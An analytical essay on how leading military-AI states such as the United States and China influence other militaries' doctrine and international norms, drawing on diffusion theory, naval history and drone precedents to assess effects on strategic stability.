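# How leading states shape norms and doctrine for military AI, and what this does to strategic stability

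## What it means to lead in military AI, and what strategic stability is

Military AI means the machine-learning and autonomous systems that armed forces use for tasks ranging from sorting satellite images and drafting plans to steering weapons. A few states have gone furthest with it. The United States used targeting software throughout its air war against Iran in early 2026. Russia and Ukraine build millions of drones, Israel reportedly used machine learning to recommend targets in Gaza, and Chinese laboratories train AI models that come close to the best American ones. Other governments study these states, buy from them, argue with them over rules and arm against them, so an early adopter can influence how others use the technology. Whether that influence makes war between major powers more or less likely is disputed, and the answer matters greatly because several of these powers have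 nuclear weapons.

Most military AI in use today is decision support: software that recommends targets, plans or assessments to a human, who formally decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Many systems fall between the two. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Jake Steckler, 2026) describes some Ukrainian drones on which a pilot picks the target and software keeps the drone flying at it if jamming cuts the radio link. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University urged lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

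### Three kinds of lead

A state may lead in military AI because it has the best technology, because it has deployed more of it in operational networks and units than anyone else, or because it has rewritten its doctrine and reorganised its forces to exploit it. A first mover, in the strict sense, is the state that first fields a capability and organises its forces around it, even if someone else invented it.

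American targeting software shows how far apart these leads can be. Palantir's Maven Smart System, whose development began in 2017, gathers intelligence from many sources onto one screen and helps analysts find and rank targets. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision, which recognises objects in images, raised the number of targets operators could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000.

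Good models alone would not have produced those numbers. A targeting cell also needs classified networks that can run the model, data that the model can read, operators who trust the output, and a contract with the model's owner. Any of these can fail. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI programme said the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. An army can also struggle to obtain the world's best models even when they are made in its own country. *Losing the War of the Future*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Paul Scharre (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted limits on its use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

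Maven did reach the field, so the United States led in both technology and fielding, but Steckler doubts that it had the remaining kind of lead. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, against a reported capacity to process 5,000 a day. The comparison is rough, since analysts process many targets that are never struck, but it suggests that aircraft, munitions, or the humans who approve strikes now limit the pace, rather than software. Steckler judges that faster targeting brought neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights, and compares the tally of strikes to the sortie counts of the Vietnam War, a notoriously poor measure of success.

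Scharre's example of a change in doctrine and organisation is the drone swarm. Instead of piloting single aircraft, operators would command hundreds or thousands of drones that coordinate among themselves. The military would then have to decide what orders a swarm can take and how much of the existing chain of command is still needed, which laboratory work cannot settle.

A country can waste a technical lead, as Britain did with aircraft carriers. Britain was the first to innovate with carriers and had some of the most advanced aircraft technology of the time, but Japan and the United States had overtaken it by the eve of the Second World War. Scharre attributes this to obstacles within the British military, above all the decision to give naval aviation to the Royal Air Force instead of the navy. Scharre also cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that in land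 wars from 1956 to 1992 the opponents' military technology differed in age by less than three years on average. Equipment alone therefore rarely separated the two sides by much, though this does not prove that the way forces use their equipment wins wars.

### Concept, doctrine, norm and law

When a military changes how it fights, the change often appears first as an operational concept, a description of how to combine forces and technologies to achieve a military result. For example, a staff paper might propose using a thousand cheap drones to exhaust an enemy's air defences before any crewed aircraft arrives. Nobody is required to follow the concept, but if exercises or a war show that it works, the military may write it into doctrine, its authoritative guidance on how it fights. Officers will then train and plan by it.

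Concepts and doctrine belong to a single state or alliance, whereas a norm is an expectation about proper conduct shared across borders, whether or not it is also law. Law binds states through treaties they have joined or through long-settled custom, and a state that breaks it incurs legal responsibility as well as disapproval.

The United States and China have both stated that nuclear weapons should stay under human control, though no treaty yet binds them to it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States made it national policy to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, takes this agreement as a sign that even these two rivals share an interest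 in avoiding a war that neither intends.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or engage in an arms race. Horowitz focuses on the first of these, describing a stable situation as one in which neither side feels pressure to attack before the other, so war comes only if somebody deliberately chooses it. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Luba Zatsepina (2026) follows the nuclear scholar James Acton in defining strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to engage in a nuclear arms race.

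First-strike stability depends mainly on the forces themselves. Suppose two states have 100 nuclear missiles each. If a surprise attack could destroy only 50 of the other side's missiles, the victim could retaliate with the remaining 50, and attacking would be suicidal. Nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate are called a second-strike capability. Now suppose better sensors let either side find and destroy 98 of the other's missiles. The remaining two might not deter an attack. Each state then has a reason to strike first, and knowing that the other does too gives it a further reason.

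Crisis stability concerns what happens once a confrontation has begun, and it can fail even when both arsenals are secure. Zatsepina distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Accidental escalation follows from a malfunction or another unplanned event. Deliberate escalation occurs when a state knowingly crosses a threshold. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts intentionally but the other side sees the act as more serious than the state intended. Zatsepina worries most about inadvertent escalation because better engineering does not remove it. An AI system can work exactly as designed and still misinterpret a rival's signal, at a speed that leaves people little time to notice.

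Arms-race stability exists when neither side expects to become safer by building more weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. It reports that scholars tend to reject the label "AI arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They do accept that the wider competition could include a true arms race in military applications.

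Strengthening one part of strategic stability can weaken another. A state that moves more of its missiles onto submarines makes a first strike against it less likely to succeed. But its rival may respond by building anti-submarine forces and more submarines of its own, which speeds up the arms race.

### The security dilemma

Arms races can start between states that only want to be safe. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, both want to avoid war. A buys targeting software so it can halt an invasion within hours. The same software could also find B's airfields and missile launchers, and B cannot verify A's intentions. B buys similar software and puts its launchers on higher alert. A interprets the alert as preparation to attack and buys more software.

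To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each state values mutual restraint at 3, being the only one with the software at 2 (it gains some security but frightens its neighbour), mutual adoption at 1, and being the only one without it at 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, then restraint is worth 3*p* to A and adoption is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore the better choice for A only if *p* is above one half.

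Suppose A comes to believe that whoever falls behind will lose a war outright, and so values being left behind at −3 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3, and A must be more than 80 per cent sure that B will also hold back before restraint makes sense. A now expects falling behind to do it more harm, but neither state has become more aggressive.

Zatsepina argues that AI is having this effect on the major powers, each of which fears falling behind. She bases this conceptual argument on a reading of Russian doctrine and statements, and makes no claim about what AI Russia has actually put into its nuclear decision-making. Hatz notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is digital and hard to detect, which lends the argument some support. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has but not what software a headquarters runs, so A has little evidence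 for estimating *p*.

### Who leads in what at the end of 2026

The United States is several months ahead in frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026 and put it about 8 months behind.

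Other accounts make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index measured a difference of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. The two kinds of figure need not conflict, because months of progress can add only a few points when strong models already score near the top of a test. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world* (2026) went further, reporting that a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI had nearly erased the American lead, but it relied on tests of front-end coding, a narrow skill. CAISI's comparison when the model was released was preliminary, and its estimate of the model's hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

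Press reports on the gap have since shifted. In mid-September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing it. By late November, Sayem Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

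The American advantage in computing power is more secure. American companies hold key chokepoints in the supply chain for advanced chips, and export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy. The Trump administration loosened those controls in January 2026 by approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but as of April no H200s had reached China. Computing power determines how widely a military can use a model once it has one. Scharre compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age.

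The order is reversed for cheap drones. Ukraine makes four million a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. Russia also produces millions of unmanned systems, according to Steckler. China is strong further up the supply chain. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for hobbyist drones, which small military drones developed from, and American-made drones often still contain Chinese parts. Replicator, a 2023 American programme, aimed to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly but yielded hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to produce 340,000 drones by 2027.

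Combat experience is split among several countries. Russia and Ukraine know most about fighting with and against drones, which now cause most Russian casualties. That experience feeds back into drone design. According to a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Steckler, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The United States has the most practice with language models in a large air campaign, and Israel has experience from Gaza. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam.

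### How long a lead can last

Scharre argues that the United States will not gain as long a lead in drones and AI as it once had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. Those technologies came from military planning in the 1970s, helped it defeat the Iraqi army in 1991, and still gave it an advantage in 2003. In 2014 the Pentagon launched a strategy that relied on robotics and AI to provide a similar advantage. Scharre thinks this cannot work because these technologies come from a commercial sector whose products spread around the world. AI models spread through distillation and because some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Scharre thinks export controls and delayed releases might extend a three-month lead to 18 months, and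 that the United States should spend that time learning to use the technology it has.

The drone part of this argument has better evidence. In 39 days Iran, by far the weaker side, launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. A Patriot interceptor costs $4 million, and the Shahed drone it may have to stop costs $35,000 or less. But this evidence is about cheap weapons and has little bearing on AI.

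"Parity" is too strong a word for a gap of seven or eight months in AI. The gap may still be too short to matter to an institution so slow that, by Steckler's account, it took twelve years to replace its fitness test. It would matter more if models improved so quickly that seven months separated one generation of weapons from the next, or if American companies withheld their best models from the public and supplied them to the Pentagon. Scharre's own advice to hold back China's computing power also assumes that America has an advantage in computing power worth defending. The issue of Foreign Affairs that carried the essay, *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), also included an essay by Dennis Blair, a retired American admiral, that describes China's military edge as a mirage in its title.

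### From lead to influence

A state with any of these kinds of lead can affect others in four main ways. First, other militaries study what seems to have worked and copy it or adapt it to their own means. Second, the state can propose rules, as the United States did with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which some sixty countries have endorsed. Third, its conduct in war sets precedents regardless of any declarations, and other armed forces can now cite the use of targeting systems in Gaza and Iran. Fourth, it can export its systems, even if it leads in nothing else. Iran supplied Russia with thousands of drones for the war in Ukraine, and Russia has since built tens of thousands more to Iranian designs.

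## How other militaries copy, adapt or counter a first adopter's doctrine

Horowitz's dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, lists four ways a military can respond when another succeeds with a new way of fighting: adopt the innovation, counter it, ally with others, or shift towards neutrality. How long the first mover stays ahead depends on which of these its rivals choose and how hard the innovation is to copy.

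### Money and reorganisation

Under adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz (2010) set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the money and organisational change that a military innovation requires determine who adopts it and how fast. The money required depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. On the organisational side, an innovation may require new kinds of recruits and training, or threaten the people who hold the most prestigious posts, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Horowitz calls the ability to absorb such changes organisational capital, and expects more of it in forces that are young, spend heavily on research and take a broad view of their job.

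How a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and how much reorganisation it requires, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, and they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Many states that could have built them relied on an alliance with the United States instead. Suicide bombing requires little money but a great deal of reorganisation. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both old and previously successful, never did. When an innovation requires a great deal of both, few states can follow and the first mover's advantage lasts. Innovations that require major reorganisation are also the greatest threat to the leading power, because it can afford new equipment but may refuse to dismantle the arrangements that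 made it strong.

The theory can predict which forces will adapt only if their adaptability can be measured beforehand. Otherwise, it can be made to fit any outcome. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for reviews of security scholarship, objected to Horowitz measuring terrorist groups' adaptability by their age, and proposed using size instead. A new but very large force would score well on one measure and badly on the other.

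### Is copying quick or slow?

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that competition makes states imitate the successful, because those that fall behind risk defeat. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that Waltz at first expected this to happen quickly, but later research found the process far more complicated. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country acquired railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move armies rapidly. Competition then drove other militaries to reorganise in the same way, as Waltz's theory predicts, but only well after they had acquired the equipment.

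Imitation is also poor evidence that a method works. Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence, which suggests that militaries often model themselves on more powerful ones even when doing so doesn't help them.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argued that copying weapons has become much harder since the late nineteenth century because weapons have become much more complex. They compared Imperial Germany, which soon built battleships to match Britain's, with China, which struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive espionage. In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, they said that stolen designs are not enough because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. Thousands of engineers hold it through experience,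 and it is not written in blueprints. An impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly misplaced fastener can ruin an aircraft. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but according to Mauro Gilli its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests in 2019.

In War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, the Gillis gave 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code as a relatively low error rate for software. At that rate, a million lines contain 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter runs on millions of lines. The military analyst Robert Farley wrote in *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019) that if the Gillis are right, the first mover's advantage may be growing.

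Farley doubted the comparison, arguing that the battleship mostly rearranged existing technologies whereas stealth required new research, so Germany may have had the easier task. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the battleship was the most complex weapon of its day and used components that were barely ready, while the American F-22 fighter refined stealth technology that already existed. Their answer is reasonable, but with only one case from each period, it is hard to separate the effect of the period from the effect of the weapon. Farley also pointed out, in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, which can let states buy weapons instead of copying them.

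Events have contradicted much of the Gillis' view of drones. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli used the word "surreal" for the fear, common between 2012 and 2016, that cheap drones would spread widely and that drone wars were near. Russia and Ukraine now build drones by the million. The Gillis were right that simple countermeasures defeat many drones, which is why Ukrainian engineers added AI navigation. But the case suggests that the Gillis' argument about complexity applies to complex weapons and not to cheap ones.

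Copying also takes less time when the first adopter is slow to change. According to a 2020 essay from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, many frontline American systems were upgraded versions of those used in the Gulf War almost thirty years earlier.

### HMS Dreadnought

Battleships of the early 1900s carried a few heavy guns and many lighter ones. Germany's Deutschland class, which entered service from 1906, had four 28-centimetre guns and fourteen 17-centimetre guns, and could reach 18.5 knots. HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, had ten 30.5-centimetre guns and steam turbines, and could reach 21 knots.

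Japan and the United States had the idea of an all-big-gun ship before Britain did, and Japan began building the *Satsuma* five months before Britain began *Dreadnought*, according to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*. Britain finished first because it built faster. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, stockpiled materials before the design was final and delayed other ships, so *Dreadnought* took only 14 months to build. American yards began their first two ships of the type in December 1906 and completed them in early 1910, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS*.

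*Dreadnought* forced navies around the world to redesign their battleships. But it also made Britain's own large fleet of older battleships obsolete, and in the newest class Britain led by a single ship, as The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete* points out. Horowitz argues that this change helped newer naval powers such as Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because they had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. By 1910 even Brazil had ships more powerful than *Dreadnought*.

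Adoption-capacity theory explains this speed. The new ships were expensive, but a navy could fit them into its existing battle line under the same admirals. Any state with enough money and access to a capable shipyard could acquire them.

It was harder to judge how fast Germany could build dreadnoughts, and the British got it wrong. They had expected Germany to have 13 by the spring of 1912. In early 1909, reports that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of schedule raised that estimate to 17 and possibly 21, while Britain was due to have 18 by then. Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts the year before. Now crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the cabinet agreed to a large programme. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

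The reports were accurate. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that Germany had promised two contracts early, and that Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, admitted it in parliament. British naval attachés had also toured the shipyards and the Krupp gun works and rightly reported enormous capacity. But the British wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. The Admiralty's surviving papers show little awareness that a near-monopoly delivered armour plate late and that the procurement system kept changing designs. These bottlenecks, rather than the capacity the attachés had seen, limited the speed of construction, and Germany still took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship.

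Britain's lead in dreadnought design disappeared within a few years, but it could still build more ships than any other country. When war broke out in 1914, it had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17.

### The advantage of going second

Before Fisher, Britain had often benefited from letting other navies experiment first. *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) describes a deliberate policy of conservative design. If another navy found something useful, Britain's larger shipyards could field an improved version before the inventor did. A second mover avoids paying for failed experiments and has less equipment to scrap, but it must notice in time which experiments have worked and then outproduce the state that made them.

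An article in China-US Focus suggested that the United States could use the same approach against China, letting it lead in some costly military technologies and then imitating the results. In AI, the United States could catch up quickly in anything that depends on computing power, because it has more of it, while China's manufacturers could quickly copy a drone design that had worked in someone else's war.

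Fisher wanted something more radical than a better battleship. He thought torpedoes had made the battle fleet too vulnerable near enemy coasts, so he planned to defend Britain with submarines and use fast, lightly armoured battlecruisers to protect the empire and its trade. Other navies copied *Dreadnought* instead. Even the British Admiralty put its battlecruisers into the traditional battle fleet, where their thin armour left them vulnerable. Ross speculates that if Britain had built only battlecruisers, Germany would not have known how to respond, since it lacked the overseas bases to use such ships well. Nobody can test that, but the reasoning is sound, because a leader keeps its advantage longer when the innovation depends on something its rivals lack.

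### Aircraft carriers

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first wanted its aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships. Scharre blames Britain's later decline in carrier aviation on the Royal Air Force's control of naval aircraft, while Horowitz points to the navy's commitment to the battleship. Both explanations are organisational, and more money would not have solved either problem.

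Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships, and they came to use the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own far beyond the range of any gun. Six Japanese carriers launched the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. At Midway the following June, American carrier aircraft sank four of those six, and the United States lost one carrier.

After that everyone knew what carriers were for, but few states managed to use them that way. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 China had been working on carrier operations for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only starting to become competent. Launching and recovering aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of the fleet takes long practice, which fits the Gillis' argument about tacit knowledge. Britain therefore lost its lead in about twenty years, while the American lead in carrier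 warfare has lasted for generations.

### Countering instead of copying

Horowitz found that far more countries responded to American carriers by buying submarines and anti-ship missiles than by trying to match them. They did so because these weapons are much cheaper. Gady put the price of a long-range anti-ship missile at between a couple of hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, and that of the newest American carrier at more than $13 billion, enough to buy about 13,000 missiles at a million dollars each. Mauro Gilli replied that China is building carriers too, which would make little sense if it thought missiles were enough. He added that a leading state can also force its rivals to spend money. The American B-1 bomber, for example, forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences.

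In the late nineteenth century, France and Russia could not match the British battle fleet, so they tried to counter it by building fast cruisers to attack merchant shipping. Britain responded by building even more cruisers, which badly strained its finances. But the French fleet suited only a war against Britain, and by 1905 France was aligning with Britain against Germany.

According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, Germany's focus on battleships led it to neglect submarines, which did more than the battleships in the First World War but were too few to be decisive.

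An opponent of an AI-equipped military can jam its radio links, feed false signals to its sensors, hack its software or hide among decoys. The opponent can also send so many cheap weapons that good targeting stops mattering, much as Iran did with its drones. None of this requires a good AI model or much computing power. Horowitz expects military AI to need special protection against hacking and deception, which would make it more expensive than its civilian equivalent and slower to copy.

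### What spreads easily in AI, and what does not

In a 2018 article, Horowitz applied the theory to AI and argued that the first mover's advantage depends on where the useful technology comes from. If militaries mostly adapt commercial AI, it should spread fast and the first mover should gain little. If the most valuable uses have no civilian counterpart, as with software that coordinates a whole battle, the first mover could stay ahead for much longer. In either case, training an advanced model takes a great deal of hardware, but running the finished model takes far less, and it can be copied like any other file.

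Both conditions now exist side by side. The ratings below are rough judgements based on Horowitz's two costs.

| Capability | Money | Reorganisation | Likely spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | Low | Modest for a few, large for thousands | Fast, even to poor states |
| Open-weight language models for staff work | Low | Low | Fast, often without official approval |
| Image recognition for intelligence analysts | Moderate | Low | Fast among rich militaries |
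| Drone swarms that replace crewed aircraft | Moderate | High | Slow, with newer forces perhaps ahead |
| Software that coordinates a whole battle | High | High | Slowest |

AI reaches the field quickly. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that Project Maven, the American programme behind the Maven Smart System, went from training algorithms to live operations in under a year. Developers of Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, sent updates to units in combat within days. Soldiers also adopt commercial tools on their own initiative, as they did with satellite navigation receivers in the 1990s, so a technology can enter an army before the defence ministry decides to adopt it.

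Militaries take longer to develop doctrine and training than to adopt the technology. India deployed an AI air-defence network called Akashteer in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it. NATO members set different thresholds for the confidence level a system's output must reach before anyone acts on it. In a hypothetical example from Kreps, two allied teams have both adopted the technology but do not share a doctrine. They receive the same intelligence, and one fires on the machine's recommendation while the other waits for a human to review it.

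Data is another obstacle. An army has few recordings of the enemy equipment it most needs to recognise, whereas an online retailer collects data from millions of customers every day. The recordings an army does have may come from a different climate or an earlier war. An ally willing to share its model may still withhold the classified images that make the model useful. Test results also transfer poorly, since a system that proved reliable on one army's sensors may fail on another's.

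So far militaries have been quickest to adopt AI that doesn't disrupt their hierarchies. Maven, for example, helps analysts sort drone footage without threatening anyone's status. The X-47B, an experimental American drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, might have led to an aircraft that competed with crewed ones. The US Navy instead funded the MQ-25, an unmanned tanker that refuels crewed fighters. In early 2024 most armed forces with AI programmes were also trying to do existing jobs better, much as the Royal Navy once used carrier aircraft to spot for battleships. Many were copying the Pentagon's new offices and procedures.

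### How long an AI lead should last

Suppose the leader obtains a new AI model today and needs 60 months to retrain its staff and rebuild its networks. A rival obtains an equally good model 8 months later. Who finishes first, and by how much, then depends on how long the rival takes to reorganise. If it also needs 60 months, it finishes 8 months after the leader. If it needs only 40, it finishes in month 48, a year before the leader. If it needs 120, it finishes 68 months after the leader.

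If Waltz is right, the American lead should be short, because the air war against Iran showed every government what American targeting software could do. If rich rivals with good reason to fear the United States still had nothing comparable in the early 2030s, that would count against his claim. Widespread countering would be weaker evidence against it, because countering is also a response to competition.

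Horowitz's theory implies that a first adopter's lead should be short in image recognition and cheap drones but long in battle-management software, and that a rival more willing to reorganise could overtake the leader. It would be evidence against the theory if drone swarms displaced pilots in large, established air forces as quickly as image recognition reached those forces' analysts. To test this fairly, researchers would have to rate in advance how much organisational change each technology requires.

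The Gillis' argument implies that a state with a lead in complete systems will keep it for many years, even if every component is for sale. The argument would be refuted if a state with little experience used downloaded models and stolen code to build a battle network as good as the American one within two or three years. Coding models might make this easier. If they can find and fix the thousands of defects that now take experienced engineers years, a state that downloads them will also get part of the tacit knowledge on which the Gillis' argument depends.

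Horowitz's account fits the present evidence best. Cheap drones and open-weight models have spread faster than the Gillis' argument implies, while doctrine and organisation have changed more slowly than Waltz's implies. The gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models is consistent with all three accounts.

A short lead would not necessarily calm the competition. Horowitz expects a security dilemma whether the lead is short or long. If AI spreads slowly, states will fear falling behind for good, and if it spreads quickly, they will feel they must race to keep up. He also expects states to assume the worst because they cannot easily observe each other's software. The British assumed the worst about German shipbuilding in 1909, even though they could visit the shipyards.

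## How a leading state's statements and conduct become norms

Rivals that cannot inspect each other's software might still worry less if they shared firm expectations about how armed forces will use it. A leading state is better able than most to create such expectations or prevent them from forming.

### How a norm spreads

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described the life of a norm in three stages. A norm emerges when a few committed people or governments, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, persuade others that some conduct is wrong or required. One such person was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Its campaigning led to the first Geneva Convention, which protects the wounded and those who treat them. Once enough states accept a norm, it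 reaches a tipping point, and others join quickly because they care how their peers and their own citizens see them. In the last stage, internalisation, states comply without debating the norm, just as few people now debate whether armies should spare medics.

A norm can spread around the world without a great power adopting it first, as women's suffrage did. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took 82 years for twenty states to give women the vote, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

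Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted them, though they had no theory of why. Which states adopt the norm also matters. They called a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. A landlocked country, for example, would not be critical to a norm against building aircraft carriers.

A signature is weak evidence that a state has accepted a norm. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, warn of "norm signalling", in which a state endorses a norm for the sake of its reputation without changing its behaviour. The excuses a state makes for not following a norm are better evidence. In the 1990s American officials felt obliged to explain why they still needed landmines in South Korea, which suggests that they recognised a norm against mines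 even while keeping theirs.

Finnemore and Sikkink's account leaves open what a dominant state can do that others cannot. Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990) argued in *Socialization and hegemonic power* that such a state can change foreign leaders' beliefs as well as their incentives. They called this change in beliefs socialisation, and proposed that it happens mainly after wars and political crises, when old ruling coalitions have broken up. It works more through elites than through the public, and usually starts with coercion or material inducements, but the new beliefs later have effects that the inducements alone cannot explain.

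Ikenberry and Kupchan's cases included American diplomacy after both world wars and British rule in India and Egypt. After 1945, the United States occupied Germany and Japan and rebuilt their institutions, while in Britain and France it relied on dense economic and military ties. They used these cases to develop their hypotheses and did not present them as a conclusive test. The process they describe depends on what the leading state believes, unlike the imitation that Waltz described.

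If they are right, American ideas about military AI should have the most influence on allies whose officers train with Americans and use American equipment. There is little reason to expect the same influence on China or Russia, whose leaders do not depend on the United States and have not just lost a war to it. Even allies' motives are hard to identify. An ally may insist on human approval of strikes because its generals think it right, or because it wants to keep receiving American software. It would act the same way in either case until the United States changed its own policy.

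### Four channels

A leading military power can influence norms through the policies it declares, the way it fights, the technical standards and export terms it sets, and the rules it refuses to accept.

A declaration lets a state define a problem before others do. Other governments then argue over its wording instead of starting afresh, and a powerful state has more opportunities to argue for its position. The United States tried this in 2023 with its Political Declaration on military AI. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) warned that the text could "die on the vine" without significant American effort. A new government can also usually drop a declaration without asking its legislature.

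Conduct in war can create a norm that nobody intended. Customary international law develops from what states generally do in the belief that they are acting lawfully, so a leading state's actions, its legal explanations and other states' silence can all contribute to it. In September 2014 the United States told the UN Security Council that it could strike Islamic State in Syria because the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop the group. The following July, Turkey justified its own strikes in Syria in almost the same words. Any state can use this argument, including states that the United States would not want to use it. Similarly, if a leading state treats a few seconds of human attention to a machine's recommendation as adequate review, other armed forces can cite its practice.

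Technical standards attract less notice. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. Officers who use such software inherit its designers' choices, including how it ranks targets and when it requires approval, even if their own governments never debated them. A seller can also attach conditions to a sale, such as where the buyer may use a weapon or whether it may resell it. These conditions work only while the buyer has no comparable seller to turn to.

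Finally, a leading state can refuse to accept a norm. Some forums decide by consensus, including the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so a single objection is enough to block agreement. Elsewhere the majority can adopt a ban anyway, but it offers little protection if the state with most of the banned weapons stays out, and that state's rivals then have a reason to stay out too. A leading state can also abandon a rule it once accepted. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* attributes part of the later growth in competitors' missile defences and manoeuvrable missiles to that decision.

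### Armed drones

The United States first fired missiles from Predator drones in Afghanistan in October 2001. In November 2002 the CIA used one to kill six people in a car in Yemen, far from any battlefield, and in 2004 it began a long campaign of drone strikes in Pakistan. American officials argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda wherever its members operated, but for years they would not publicly confirm the strikes in Pakistan. Other governments could see the strikes but did not know what limits, if any, the United States observed.

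The Obama administration came to worry about the example it was setting. In April 2012 John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, acknowledged in a speech that other nations might follow American precedents. In 2013 Obama required near certainty that no civilians would die in strikes outside war zones. In 2016 the government reported that 473 such strikes between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Independent groups had counted several times as many non-combatant deaths. In 2019 President Trump ended the requirement to publish these figures every year.

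In October 2016 more than forty governments, led by the United States, issued a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones. They agreed that international law applies to these weapons, that exporters should follow existing arms-control rules, and that governments should be open about their sales. They did not define irresponsible use or set up a way to check for it. China, Russia, Israel and Iran, which all make armed drones, did not join. Talks on more detailed standards produced no agreed text.

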